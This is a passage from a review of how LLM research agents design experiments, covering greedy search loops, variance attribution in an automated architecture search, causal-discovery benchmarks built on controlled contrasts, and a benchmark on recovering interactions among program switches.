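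The document search program, with its useless third switch, behaves the same way. Choosing a setting by the main effects from a four-run fraction always gives a score of 0.544, while the loop reaches 0.629 in five of the eight combinations of starting setting and testing order for the two real switches.

But the loop can't estimate the interactions it exploits. Estimating the interaction between two switches requires scores for all four of their combinations with everything else fixed, and a single pass visits at most three. With seven switches, a pass has eight runs, too few to estimate the 29 unknowns: the overall average, seven main effects and 21 two-factor interactions. At the end, the experimenter has a better setting and one effect per switch, measured at whatever settings the other switches had at the time.

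An agent can learn more by retesting a factor after other things have changed. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied carried its old settings over when it moved to a larger network and a harder set of images, and retested them only after a human prompted it to. Removing a technique that randomly skips layers during training had gained 0.46 percentage points on the small problem, but lost 0.60 points on the larger one. The effects of two other training settings also reversed. Because the data, the size of the network and parts of the training procedure had changed together, the reversals don't show which of these changes interacted with the settings.

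The theory also assumes that changes are as likely to help as to hurt. When an agent starts from a well-tuned script, fewer changes help, so a larger share of the apparent improvements will be due to chance.

### Greedy agents against broader searches

Yitao Li compared the greedy rule (keep only improvements) with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score to escape a dead end. The same model made the proposals, and each condition had three runs. On a task where the agent writes rules for recognizing malignant breast tumours, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy and annealing 94.1%. On predicting income from census data, greedy search averaged 0.9314 and annealing 0.9313, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three proposers working in parallel also reached 0.9313. Greedy search needed about 13 evaluations on the census task, against 28 for annealing and 33 for the parallel version.

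The accuracy results are best read as a tie. The gap on the tumour test set is about two of 114 patients. Greedy search used fewer evaluations partly because it stopped after two rounds without improvement, while annealing on the census task always ran for ten. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before the acceptance rules could have much effect. So the study supports a simple acceptance rule on small, familiar problems with 8 to 16 settings. It doesn't support changing one factor at a time, because the agent often changed several at once.

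Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *FML-bench*. They gave six search strategies the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and budget of 100 experiments, and ran each strategy three times on 18 machine-learning research tasks. The score is the improvement over the starting code, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible results. Karpathy's greedy loop averaged 0.192, and a much more elaborate tree search, which can branch off from earlier versions, averaged 0.193. The other four strategies scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

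Despite that tie, the two methods performed very differently on some tasks. On a task that requires image recognition to work under changed conditions, tree search scored 0.245 and the greedy loop scored 0.067. On training with formal privacy guarantees, the greedy loop gained 0.054 and tree search gained nothing. In Zou and colleagues' explanation, the greedy loop does well on tasks where small changes often help and stalls where most of them fail.

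They then built a seventh strategy, which starts greedy and branches out once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, the best of the seven. When they split the tasks by how common improvements were, the greedy loop ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. The new strategy ranked in the top two in both groups. This fits their explanation, but they made the split after seeing the results and tested the new strategy on the same 18 tasks. The new strategy's lead of 0.015 is also small compared with the noise. On one continual-learning task, tree search averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339 over three runs, which alone gives tree search's overall average a standard error of about 0.011.

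Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had 9 of its first 13 changes accepted, but only 6 of the next 29. The plateau ended after humans gave it access to research papers, allowed changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms, all at about the same time. In the final phase, the agent wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another variation on the current one. The loop had no way to combine two ideas that had failed separately but might have worked together.

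Karpathy wants to go beyond the single path and have many agents explore in parallel, like a research community rather than one PhD student (Fortune, 2026). *Agora* (2026) describes a similar system, in which thirteen agents shared a record of their experiments for almost twelve days and each could make one change to any earlier version. Of 1,124 scored contributions, 232 beat every earlier score. There was no single-path search on the same budget for comparison, so that number doesn't show how much the branching helped.

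### Does architecture explain 94% of the results?

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed a far less restricted search. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed complete configurations for detecting collisions in dashcam videos, and the system finished 10,469 experiments in 27 days. Li concludes that architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate) only 6%, and takes this as evidence that the agents did real architecture search rather than just tuning.

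The 94% comes from an analysis of variance. Li grouped runs by two choices: the backbone, a pretrained network that turns video frames into features, and the encoder, which combines those features over time. The explained share is

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

The analysis covers 838 runs in 12 groups, or 8% of the experiments. Most of the others ran before Li's team fixed several bugs or were recorded in older formats that the analysis couldn't use.

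The number of runs in each group affects η², even if the effect of architecture is the same. If two architectures' average scores differ by four times the spread within each, architecture explains 80% of the variance when each has half of the runs, but only 24% when one has 2% of them. The agents chose what to run after seeing earlier scores, so the 94% partly reflects how they divided their runs among architectures. When Li drew ten runs from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50%, which is still a clear effect of architecture.

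Equal groups don't remove the other effect of adaptive choice. Within each architecture, the agents picked hyperparameters they expected to work, and automatic sweeps then explored around promising configurations. If nobody tries a very bad learning rate, the learning rate will appear to matter little. The 6% therefore measures how much scores varied over the settings the agents chose to try, and a wider range of hyperparameters might have changed scores much more. It also includes variation from noise and from other design choices, such as how the network pools information over time.

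Even the architectural part comes mostly from one decision, the choice of backbone. All of the top 100 results used V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, while 92 of the bottom 100 used one trained on still images. Among runs with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance.

Li repeated the analysis on a second collision dataset with 31 randomly chosen configurations, which avoids the problem of adaptive choice. The backbone explained 33% of the variance, the encoder 16% and their interaction 27%, and Li gives the total as 75%. But the published test statistics imply that the analysis fitted about 16 architectural parameters to 31 runs. With that many parameters, noise alone would on average appear to explain 53% of the variance. By this reckoning, the backbone's effect is distinguishable from noise, but the interaction's is not. A different backbone performed best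 on this dataset, so the best choice may depend on the data.

Bugs further weaken the earlier part of the record. For much of the campaign, the program ignored the agents' choice of loss function (the error measure that training minimizes) and pooling method, so changing either had no effect. Humans had to find the fault. Because of another bug, 8,730 experiments were scored on contaminated test data.

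A variance share also can't show whether the agents searched well, because a random search over the same options would reveal a strong backbone too. Li does compare the two, and after 50 experiments the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965. But the agents' count starts after the last bug fix, ten days after they first proposed V-JEPA 2, while the random search started from scratch. Both scores are also higher than the 0.9245 that the paper gives for its best configuration, so they can't be measured on the same basis as that figure. A fair test would start both searches from the same information and repeat each several times.

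## Can agents isolate the effect of one factor?

A controlled contrast isolates one factor by holding the others fixed. This takes care because changing one factor can unintentionally change another.

### Direct and total effects

In Karpathy's five-minute training runs, for instance, a deeper network completes fewer training steps, which worsens its score. Suppose that a network with 8 layers completes 1,000 steps and scores 1.000, where lower is better. Suppose also that each extra layer reduces the number of steps by 100, and that losing 100 steps raises the score by 0.012. Depth may have no other effect, or each extra layer may also directly lower the score by 0.010.

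| | Layers | Steps | Score if depth acts only through steps | Score if depth also helps directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Add a layer, keep the time limit | 9 | 900 | 1.012 | 1.002 |
| Add a layer, keep 1,000 steps | 9 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

An agent that adds a layer and lets the number of steps fall measures the total effect of depth, including any effect of the reduced number of steps. If it keeps the steps at 1,000 instead, it measures the direct effect. When depth acts only through steps, the total effect is 0.012 and the direct effect is zero. In the last column, the two effects have opposite signs.

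Both numbers are correct, and which one a researcher needs depends on how long the model will be trained. If training will always last five minutes, the total effect is the relevant one, and the model should stay at 8 layers. A researcher planning a week of training needs the direct effect, and would be wrong to conclude from the five-minute runs that depth doesn't help.

Liu and colleagues define the direct effect of a factor X on a response Y as

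E[Y | do(X = x + 1, others = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x, others = z)]

Here E is an average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of observing it. The effect is conditional because all other factors are fixed at stated levels. If every relationship is linear, the total effect is the sum over all paths from X to Y, where each path contributes the product of the effects along it. In the last column, the direct path contributes −0.010 and the path through steps contributes (−100) × (−0.00012) = 0.012, for a total of 0.002.

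A controlled contrast therefore requires the experimenter to set X to two levels, assign units to them at random, and fix every factor that lies between X and the response. Random assignment balances the factors that X doesn't influence, on average. The experimenter also needs enough units to distinguish the difference between the groups from noise. If they can't set an intermediate factor, they can record its value and correct for it with a regression, as long as no unmeasured cause affects both that factor and the response.

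### A simulated population with prices

Causal Discovery Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether agents can find the direct causes of an outcome. It covers 13 models from five vendors in 6,727 episodes, each one agent's attempt at one simulated population. In 3,802 episodes, all effects are linear. In the other 2,925, the direct effects on the outcome follow curves, and the agent knows six possible families of curve but not which one applies.

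The agent pays for every unit it samples, and a unit costs more in an experiment than in an observation. In an experiment, the agent also chooses the sample size and whether to fix the variables it isn't testing or let them respond.

The budget is based on a reference cost, which is what a competent statistician would spend. It covers ten observations for each variable, then one controlled contrast for each shortlisted candidate, with enough units for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect the simulation can produce. Agents normally get five times this amount, which is enough to solve the task. A scripted procedure that runs one controlled contrast per candidate named exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials at the normal budget, but in only 79 of 300 at the reference cost.

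Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 14 of 15 cases when given ready-made controlled contrasts and 9 of 15 when given uncontrolled experiments. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Even if the 14 included all nine cases it solved with uncontrolled experiments, a gap this lopsided would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The agent also had ways to correct for the variables that the uncontrolled experiments left free, because it was given a set of observations and could buy more data.

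The kinds of errors agents made depended on the type of causal network. Among errors that the researchers could trace to a cause, uncontrolled tests accounted for only 1% in networks where no variable acts through another, but 44% in networks with intermediate variables. Larger networks mainly led agents to leave more candidates unsettled. As random networks grew from 6 to 18 variables, the number of candidates that Sonnet 4.6 left unsettled rose from 4.6 to 8.5, while its accuracy on those it settled hardly changed.

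### How much of the failure is design?

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the traced errors in the linear simulation to experimental design, and 84.5% in the nonlinear one. An error counts as a design error if the agent never experimented on the candidate, tested it only without holding the others constant, or used too few units.

This attribution ignores the plain observations that agents bought. An agent that worked out a direct effect by regression on those observations would count as never having tested the candidate. To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the regressions themselves on the agents' data and reclassified each error where the regression gave the right answer. They did this for 3,643 errors from linear episodes:

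| What the agent had when it gave a wrong answer | Experiments only | Crediting regression |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment on the candidate | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Only uncontrolled tests | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| A controlled test with too few units | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Sufficient evidence, not used correctly | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence still unresolved | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The share due to design falls from 94.0% to 31.3%. The lower figure favors the agents, because they never ran the regressions. But it means most wrong answers came from agents that already had the data for a right one. Whether that is a failure of design or of analysis depends on whether the agent had such a regression in mind when it bought the observations, which its purchase log doesn't show.

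The headline figure mostly reflects one of the thirteen models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers used for most of their detailed tests, made 93% of the errors. The corresponding figures for the other three models with at least twenty errors are similar, from 85.8% to 96.7%, but each is based on between 30 and 134 errors.

### Some models do it without being told

Six models worked on the same fifteen linear populations. Two ran about ten controlled contrasts per episode, and the other four ran at most one. Of the 40 measures that Liu and colleagues recorded, only the number of controlled contrasts split the models cleanly into a strong and a weak group. Gemini 3.8 Flash, though from Google's cheaper line, named exactly the right causes in 93% of episodes, more than any of the "pro" models tested.

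On a separate, harder set of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 91% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 36%. Each model in that comparison had its own eleven populations, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

The split is much less stark in the nonlinear simulation. Eight of the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran a median of 5 to 12 controlled experiments per episode without any advice on strategy. Only Qwen3.7 Plus and the two versions of Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended thinking, had medians of 0 or 1. So by late 2026, failing to run controlled experiments was a weakness of only some language models.

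### What changed the agents' behaviour

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies that left the model itself unchanged. Some produced more correct answers without more controlled testing. These are the results in the linear simulation:

| Remedy | Episodes with exactly the right causes | Controlled testing |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | From 17% to 78% | From none to 15% of episodes |
| Four basic statistical tools | Higher than with 125 times the budget and no tools | Under 0.5 contrasts per episode |
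| Tools for checking causal structure | Little change | Under 0.5 contrasts per episode |
| A cap on the size of each purchase | From 21% to 64% | From 22% to 73% of episodes |
| A written five-step procedure | 87%, 73% and 40% for three models | From none to 2.7–4.5 contrasts per episode |

With a larger budget, the agent tested more candidates but didn't test them better. Errors on untested candidates fell from 90% of all errors to zero, while errors from uncontrolled tests rose from 6% to 81%, although only 16 errors remained at the top budget. The statistical tools helped by letting the agent analyse cheap observations, which reduced its need for experiments. In the nonlinear simulation, however, a larger budget raised the median number of controlled experiments from 4 to 14. Agents with a budget of 125 times the reference cost still found exactly the right causes in only 73% of episodes,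 while a scripted solver did so in 82% with just the reference cost.

The cap worked best at 7 units per purchase, close to the 6.6 units that a typical controlled contrast needs. The written procedure described the comparison itself. Its nonlinear version includes the instruction to intervene on each candidate while holding all the others fixed, so the rise in controlled experiments mostly shows that models can follow this instruction.

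Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can make a model run controlled contrasts but can't give it the underlying capability, because the three instructed models fell short of GPT-6 Astra's 100%. However, two other models that ran controlled contrasts unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, below two of the three instructed models, which weakens the conclusion. The nonlinear simulation supports it better. Instructions cut the median error of Qwen3.7 Plus's estimated curves from 0.60 to 0.16, but all eight stronger models had errors below 0.16 without instructions.

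Statistical tools do not reliably help in other settings. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents between 15 and 50 observations of a small system and a few interventions, each on a single variable, and asked for the whole causal network. The score, which penalizes both missed and false links, fell from 31.7% to 28.0% for Sonnet 4.6 when it had statistical tools, and from 22.9% to 18.8% for GPT-5.4. Agents with tools ran more tests on the data they had and intervened less. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, and random guessing scored 23.6%. One likely reason these results differ from Liu and colleagues' is that the agents in that study could easily collect many observations for the tools to analyze, while Deb and colleagues' agents had only a small fixed sample.

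### Is the one-at-a-time yardstick fair?

Controlled contrasts are not the only experiments that identify direct effects. Suppose an agent can set both the depth of a network and the number of training steps, and makes two comparisons:

- 9 layers and 1,100 steps against 8 layers and 1,000 steps
- 9 layers and 1,000 steps against 8 layers and 1,100 steps

Both factors change in each comparison. If an extra layer lowers the score by 0.010 and 100 extra steps lower it by 0.012, adding both changes the score by −0.022, and adding the layer while removing the steps changes it by +0.002. Adding these two differences and halving the result gives −0.010, the direct effect of the layer. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives −0.012, the direct effect of the steps. As in any factorial design, all four conditions contribute to both estimates. The calculation assumes that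 the two effects add up, as they do in Liu and colleagues' linear simulation.

Such designs have a theoretical justification even when the experimenter doesn't know which variables influence which. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that an experimenter who can randomize any number of variables at once needs at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments to find all the causal relations among N variables, compared with a worst case of N − 1 when each experiment randomizes only one. For 16 variables, that is 5 experiments instead of 15. The experimenter randomizes half of the variables, then half of each half, and so on, until every pair has been in an experiment that randomized one and left the other free. A final round of observation without randomization identifies any remaining causal relations. The proof assumes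 no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased sampling, and that each experiment is large enough to leave no statistical doubt.

Causal Discovery Bench would not count a plan of this kind as good design. Its score for the final answer ignores the method, so an agent that found the right causes with a factorial plan would get full credit. But when it classifies errors, it assumes that a test can tell a direct cause from an indirect one only if the purchase fixes every other candidate. That assumption holds when the other variables respond freely, but not for the pair of comparisons above. An agent that used only such comparisons would appear to have run no controlled experiments, and the benchmark could attribute its mistakes to poor control.

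This bias can't explain most of the failures. At most 20.5% of the linear errors in the table could involve misclassified factorial experiments, and the agents' answers in those cases were still wrong. In 62.3% of errors, no experiment had varied the candidate, whereas a factorial plan would have varied every candidate the agent could set.

A bigger problem with counting controlled contrasts is that it gives no credit for plain observations. A scripted regression on observations alone found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials at the reference cost, a fifth of the normal budget. Six language models together did so in 16 of 48 episodes, at a median of 8.6 times the reference cost. So the lowest-cost good strategy in this benchmark involves no experiments and would score zero on controlled contrasts. It works because the simulation has no hidden causes, which is seldom a safe assumption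 outside a simulation. Comparison with scripted methods is therefore a more informative test of design than the number of controlled contrasts, and the agents do badly on it.

### Right answers without the right causes

In other simulations, too, agents can succeed at a task while misunderstanding its causes. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent must predict the resonance frequency of a crystal whose properties influence one another by hidden rules. The agent sees some earlier measurements, can adjust one property of a test crystal at a time, and states which properties it thinks affect which.

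In tasks with six variables, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it could only observe, but its causal links scored 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its score for causal links rose to 0.80. The other properties in this laboratory still respond to each adjustment, so the agent can't hold them fixed and has to work out the direct effects from the recorded values.

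The researchers also gave the smaller GPT-5 mini a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. In tasks with four variables, this raised its correct predictions from 48% to 90% but made the causal links it inferred less accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that data from good experiments can't replace the agent's own choice of experiments. However, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with ready-made contrasts, so the problem may instead be that the interventions given to GPT-5 mini were not controlled contrasts, and so helped it fit an equation more than they helped it separate direct effects from indirect ones.

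Agents in this study typically stopped with about half of their interventions unused, whether or not they succeeded. Failed runs often ended with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. Asking the agent to check its theory against the data before answering raised success from 48% to 60%, or about six more tasks out of 50.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents misleading evidence. An agent divides armour among seven parts of a drone, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and then submits a final design. In one family of scenarios, the best design leaves the antenna exposed because a working antenna gives off signals that attract enemies. Surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas, which could mislead an agent into protecting the antenna.

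The designer can avoid this problem with a simple experiment that changes the antenna's armour, leaves the other six parts alone, and compares survival rates. The designer needs to know the armour's total effect on survival. Armour matters because it keeps the antenna working, so an experiment that held the antenna's condition fixed would leave out the antenna damage that kills the drones.

None of the 30 models reliably isolated the effect of one factor. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78–85%. Language models graded the agents' reports and gave only 5–7% of sessions any credit for explaining the causes. *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), a summary by MBZUAI, the university that led the work, puts the five best models near the maximum for experimental design. But that score depends on whether the report cites concrete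 results, so a high score doesn't mean that the comparisons were controlled.

The records of what agents deployed are better evidence, though they need careful reading. In 74.4% of 504 sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, which Chen and colleagues count as a failure to explore. By this rule, a textbook design that tests seven factors at two levels each in eight runs would fail on every factor. The agent made a clearer mistake in 9.7% of sessions, when it found a suitably low value for the antenna and then submitted a high one. Another agent abandoned low armour after seeing 70% survival, but it may have been reacting to random variation. If it split its drones evenly, each batch had 20, which gives the survival rate a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

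*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on repairing a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, so it can't try every control separately. Most of the open-weight models separately tested a control that acts on the true cause in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. GPT-6 Astra did best, producing both a working repair and a correct explanation in 43% of cases.

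A second set of tasks in the same study gives the agent the causal question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on those tasks but almost never repaired a system. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Changing one thing at a time, with and without instructions

The same differences between models appear in real training runs. In *Φ-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve machine-learning infrastructure, DeepSeek often changed several variables at once, so nobody could tell which change had worked. Qwen3.7-Max usually changed one at a time, but many of the resulting differences were no larger than the noise.

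Claude Opus 5 controlled for both problems by estimating how much repeated measurements varied and allowing for differences in the number of completed steps, the hidden link in the depth example. When a new learning-rate schedule worsened the score from 1.3646 to 1.3932, it checked that the two runs had the same seed and number of steps and nearly the same running time before attributing the change to the schedule. It inferred that training spent too long at very low learning rates and designed a schedule that reached 1.3248. This is the kind of reasoning a controlled comparison requires, though it is only one selected episode.

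A harness can also make the agent run controlled comparisons. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs drug crystallization processes using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The system follows a fixed procedure in which it changes one setting from a baseline, runs a simulator and compares the results. Over five tasks, 94% of the simulations it ran were appropriate, but it ran only 64% of those reviewers considered necessary. The simulations confirmed 76% of its hypotheses. An older model can therefore carry out controlled comparisons inside a fixed procedure, but the study doesn't show that it would have chosen to make them without one.

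Even then, an agent can draw a conclusion that its experiment doesn't support. When asked how to grow larger crystals, the system compared a run cooled at 3 degrees per hour with one cooled at 5.25. The faster rate gave larger crystals, so the system recommended cooling faster than 5.25 degrees per hour, which neither run had tested.

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change one variable at a time, with and without guidance. The agents try to discover a hidden equation by setting its variables and reading the result. The models are again old ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The agents changed exactly one variable in only 22% of steps without guidance or examples, but in 92% when instructed to do so. The researchers took the instructions from methods for teaching school students, who have similar trouble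 when learning to experiment.

Accuracy improved far less than behaviour, as it did for the weaker models in Liu and colleagues' nonlinear tests. Llama 3.3 improved from solving 13% of the equations to 25%, and GPT-4o from 16% to 20%, even though the guided version also told the agents whether each guess was correct. In a separate test, Knežević and colleagues supplied data in which one variable changed at a time. This lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 22% to 17% without worked examples, but raised it from 20% to 26% with three.

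The study labels every step that changes several variables as "non-strategic", so a factorial design would count as poor exploration. This standard is doubtful for equations such as A + B/C, where B and C interact.

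## Do agents find out how factors interact?

A controlled contrast measures a factor's effect at only one setting of the other factors. To learn how the effect changes at other settings, an agent can measure more combinations or predict the changes from what it knows about the system.

### How common interactions are

Fractional factorial designs assume that main effects are the largest, two-factor interactions are smaller, and interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Efficient planning relies on such regularities, so Xiang Li (2006), in *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, set out to measure them in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments.

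The pattern is least reliable near an optimum. Suppose the response is 10 − x² − y² − xy, where x and y are the distances of two factors from their best values. An experimenter who tests each factor at −1 and +1 gets 7 when the signs match and 9 when they differ. Both main effects are zero, but the interaction is −4. An agent that starts from a well-tuned training script may also be near an optimum.

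For WhatWorkedBench, Ning and colleagues ran every combination of switches in 36 computing tasks. The number of tasks with a reversal, 24 in the count given earlier, depends on how large the gain and the loss both have to be:

| Minimum effect, as a share of the task's response range | Tasks with a reversal (of 36) | Switches that reverse (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | 35 | 121 |
| 1% | 33 | 98 |
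| 5% | 24 | 59 |
| 10% | 16 | 31 |

At the 5% threshold, only about a third of the switches have effects that reverse sign. Interactions must be more common than reversals, since an effect can grow or shrink without changing sign.

Some of the larger reversals have plausible explanations. In a task to predict missing links in a network of characters from *Les Misérables*, a feature that favours well-connected characters raises the score by 0.308 when it is the only feature, but lowers it by 0.024 when the program already uses a measure of shared neighbours. The two features probably carry much of the same information. In a photo-restoration task, a noise filter raises the score by 0.199 if a later step sharpens the image, but lowers it by 0.041 if an earlier step has already blurred it. Sharpening amplifies noise, so removing the noise first helps, whereas a second round of smoothing mostly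 removes detail.

The smaller reversals are less reliable. In one forecasting task, the best and worst combinations differ by only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of about 0.0005 passes the 5% threshold. Each score comes from one random seed and one fixed test set, and the smallest test set has 25 points. A reversal of that size might disappear with different test data. Some switches also interact by construction. For example, a switch for the width of a filter does nothing when the filter is off.

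For eight of the tasks, Ning and colleagues report how much of the variation in scores comes from interactions among three or more switches. The share ranges from 8% to 43% and averages 26%. Each of these tasks has six switches, which gives 6 main effects, 15 two-factor interactions and 42 higher-order interactions. If all 63 were equally strong, the higher-order interactions would account for 67% of the variation. The traditional ordering therefore holds here, since a typical higher-order interaction is much weaker than a typical main effect or two-factor interaction. But an equation with only main effects and two-factor interactions would still miss about a quarter of the variation on average.

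### What WhatWorkedBench requires of an agent

Each task is a small program with four or six on-off switches, so it has 16 or 64 possible settings. The programs classify data, fit regressions, group similar items, forecast time series, restore images, search documents, find heartbeats or predict links. The agent can read the code. It starts with two scores, one with every switch off and one with every switch on, and can request a limited number of others, all at once or a few at a time. In the main comparisons, it can request 8 scores for a program with four switches and 20 for a program with six. It must then submit a predicted score for every setting. Before grading, the benchmark replaces the predictions for measured settings with the true scores.

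The grade depends on the conditional effects that the table implies, 32 for four switches and 192 for six. Let E be the average absolute error of the predicted effects, and M the average absolute size of the true effects. The main score, called recovery, is

R = max(0, 1 − E/M)

An agent that knows every conditional effect and one score can work out all the other scores, by flipping one switch at a time and adding up the effects. An agent that knows only the best setting can't do this, as an example from the paper's appendix shows with two switches, X and Y:

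| | Both off | Only X on | Only Y on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted score | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The prediction correctly identifies X alone as the best setting, but it also implies that Y raises the score by 0.9 when X is off and that X lowers the score by 0.9 when Y is on. Both effects are actually zero. The other two predicted effects are right, so E is 1.8/4 = 0.45. M is 0.5, so recovery is only 0.1.

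### Finding the optimum without learning the effects

The benchmark's numerical methods show the same gap on real programs. One of them, described earlier, fits a regression with a term for each switch and each pair of switches. It found the exact best setting on 15 of 22 tasks, but on 13 of those 15 its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than a tenth of the response range.

The method found the best setting in 15 of 22 tasks, which is little better than chance. It had scores for 10 of the 16 settings. Someone who measured ten settings at random and picked the highest would find the best one in 62.5% of tasks, or about 14 of 22, without learning anything about the effects. On the 15 tasks where the method found the best setting, its average recovery was 0.63, close to its overall average of 0.61.

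A better numerical method doesn't close the gap. The strongest one in the study, which chose its measurements to reduce uncertainty about the effects, reached a recovery of 0.70. It found the best setting on 16 tasks but got every effect within the 10% tolerance on only one. The number of tasks passed depends heavily on the tolerance, though. The regression passes on 3 tasks at 10%, 8 at 20% and 20 at 40%, so its errors are typically moderate.

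### Agents chose measurements about as well as a fixed plan

Ning and colleagues tested two language models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each task, the agents had half an hour and could run Python up to 20 times. In the first and largest set of runs, they could either write their own table of predictions or name one of two ready-made regression formulas, one with main effects only and one that also included interactions between pairs of factors. All 94 valid submissions named a formula.

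The model therefore chose only which settings to measure and which formula to apply in those submissions. With eight purchased scores, Flash picked the formula that worked better on its data in 12 of 18 attempts, which is not clearly better than chance.

To judge the choice of measurements separately, the researchers applied the same analysis to data that different methods had collected. One analysis was the regression with pairs. The other was a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an unmeasured setting from the measured ones and gives more weight to settings that differ from it in fewer switches. These are the average recoveries on six tasks:

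| Who chose the eight measurements | Regression with pairs | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, original runs | 0.550 | 0.698 |
| Flash, additional runs | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| Pro, original runs | 0.567 | 0.692 |
| Pro, additional runs | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| Spread-out design | 0.627 | 0.669 |
| Random choice | 0.523 | 0.619 |

The spread-out design always measures the setting that the regression is least certain about. This choice depends on which settings have been measured but not on their scores, so an experimenter could write the whole plan before the first run. The agents could react to each score, but gained no clear advantage. With the Gaussian process, Flash's measurements were better than the design's by 0.040 on average, with a plausible range of −0.039 to 0.132 from resampling the six tasks. In later runs on the same six tasks, Flash's measurements were worse by 0.051. Across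 all twelve tasks in the later runs, Flash was behind by 0.037 and Pro by 0.014, and both ranges include zero.

The agents seem to choose measurements better than chance when a Gaussian process analyses the data. With the regression, Flash's advantage over random choice nearly disappears, and the spread-out design is well ahead of Flash. Classical theory would predict this, because the design spreads its measurements to suit the regression equation. A good set of measurements for one analysis can be mediocre for another, and nothing in the results suggests that Flash planned its measurements for the regression.

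### Direct predictions were better than the numerical methods

In the later study, the researchers changed the prompt and the submission tool so agents could enter a complete table directly. They tested both models once on each of twelve tasks with four switches, six of them new to both models. Flash now wrote its own table every time. Its average recovery was 0.816, compared with 0.669 for a Gaussian process fitted to the same measurements, a gain of 0.147 (range 0.055 to 0.261). Flash was ahead on 11 of the 12 tasks.

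This gain came from interpreting the data, since the measurements were no better. On the six tasks that appear in both studies, the Gaussian process did worse with Flash's new measurements (0.618) than with its earlier ones (about 0.7), while Flash's own recovery rose from about 0.63 to 0.764. The studies also differ in prompt and date, so the rise can't be credited to the submission tool alone. But Flash had already been free to write its own table, and had always named a formula instead. A score from the first study would have greatly understated what Flash could do.

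The gain varies a lot across the twelve tasks, and two image-restoration tasks account for more than half of the total. On a photograph of an astronaut, Flash's recovery was 0.894 and the Gaussian process's was 0.259. The median gain is about 0.085. In a much tougher comparison, the researchers used the true scores to pick the best of three numerical methods for each task. Flash was still ahead by 0.095 on average, so it did more than choose a suitable standard method.

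Pro's results are less clear. On the 11 tasks where it submitted something, it beat the Gaussian process by an average of 0.063. On the remaining task, it obtained all eight scores but ran out of time before submitting. If that task counts as zero recovery, Pro's average gain across all 12 tasks is −0.001. The first average is better for judging what the model found out, and the second for judging what a user would have received.

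The Gaussian process also beat agents in other runs. In the first study, it beat Flash's submissions by 0.082 with eight scores obtained. On the heartbeat and network tasks, where an agent could obtain 32 of the 64 scores, Flash delivered six of eight tables. The Gaussian process did better on all six, with an average recovery of 0.455 compared with Flash's 0.303.

### Does reading the code explain the gain?

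A Gaussian process has no access to the code, which sometimes shows that two settings must have the same score, as it does for binary counts in the search program. Rules about which settings must score the same help even without a language model. When Ning and colleagues gave them to their numerical methods on six tasks with six switches, recovery rose from 0.157 to 0.389 for the regression with pairs.

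In the most direct test, Flash attempted the same six tasks three times with the code and three times with only anonymous switch names. Seeing the code made almost no difference, raising recovery by 0.010 in the first set of runs and lowering it by 0.049 in the second. However, these runs come from the study in which every submission named a regression formula. The formulas could not include knowledge about the code, so the code could have helped only in choosing the measurements or the formula. The Gaussian process did slightly worse with the measurements Flash chose after reading the code, so the code did not improve that choice.

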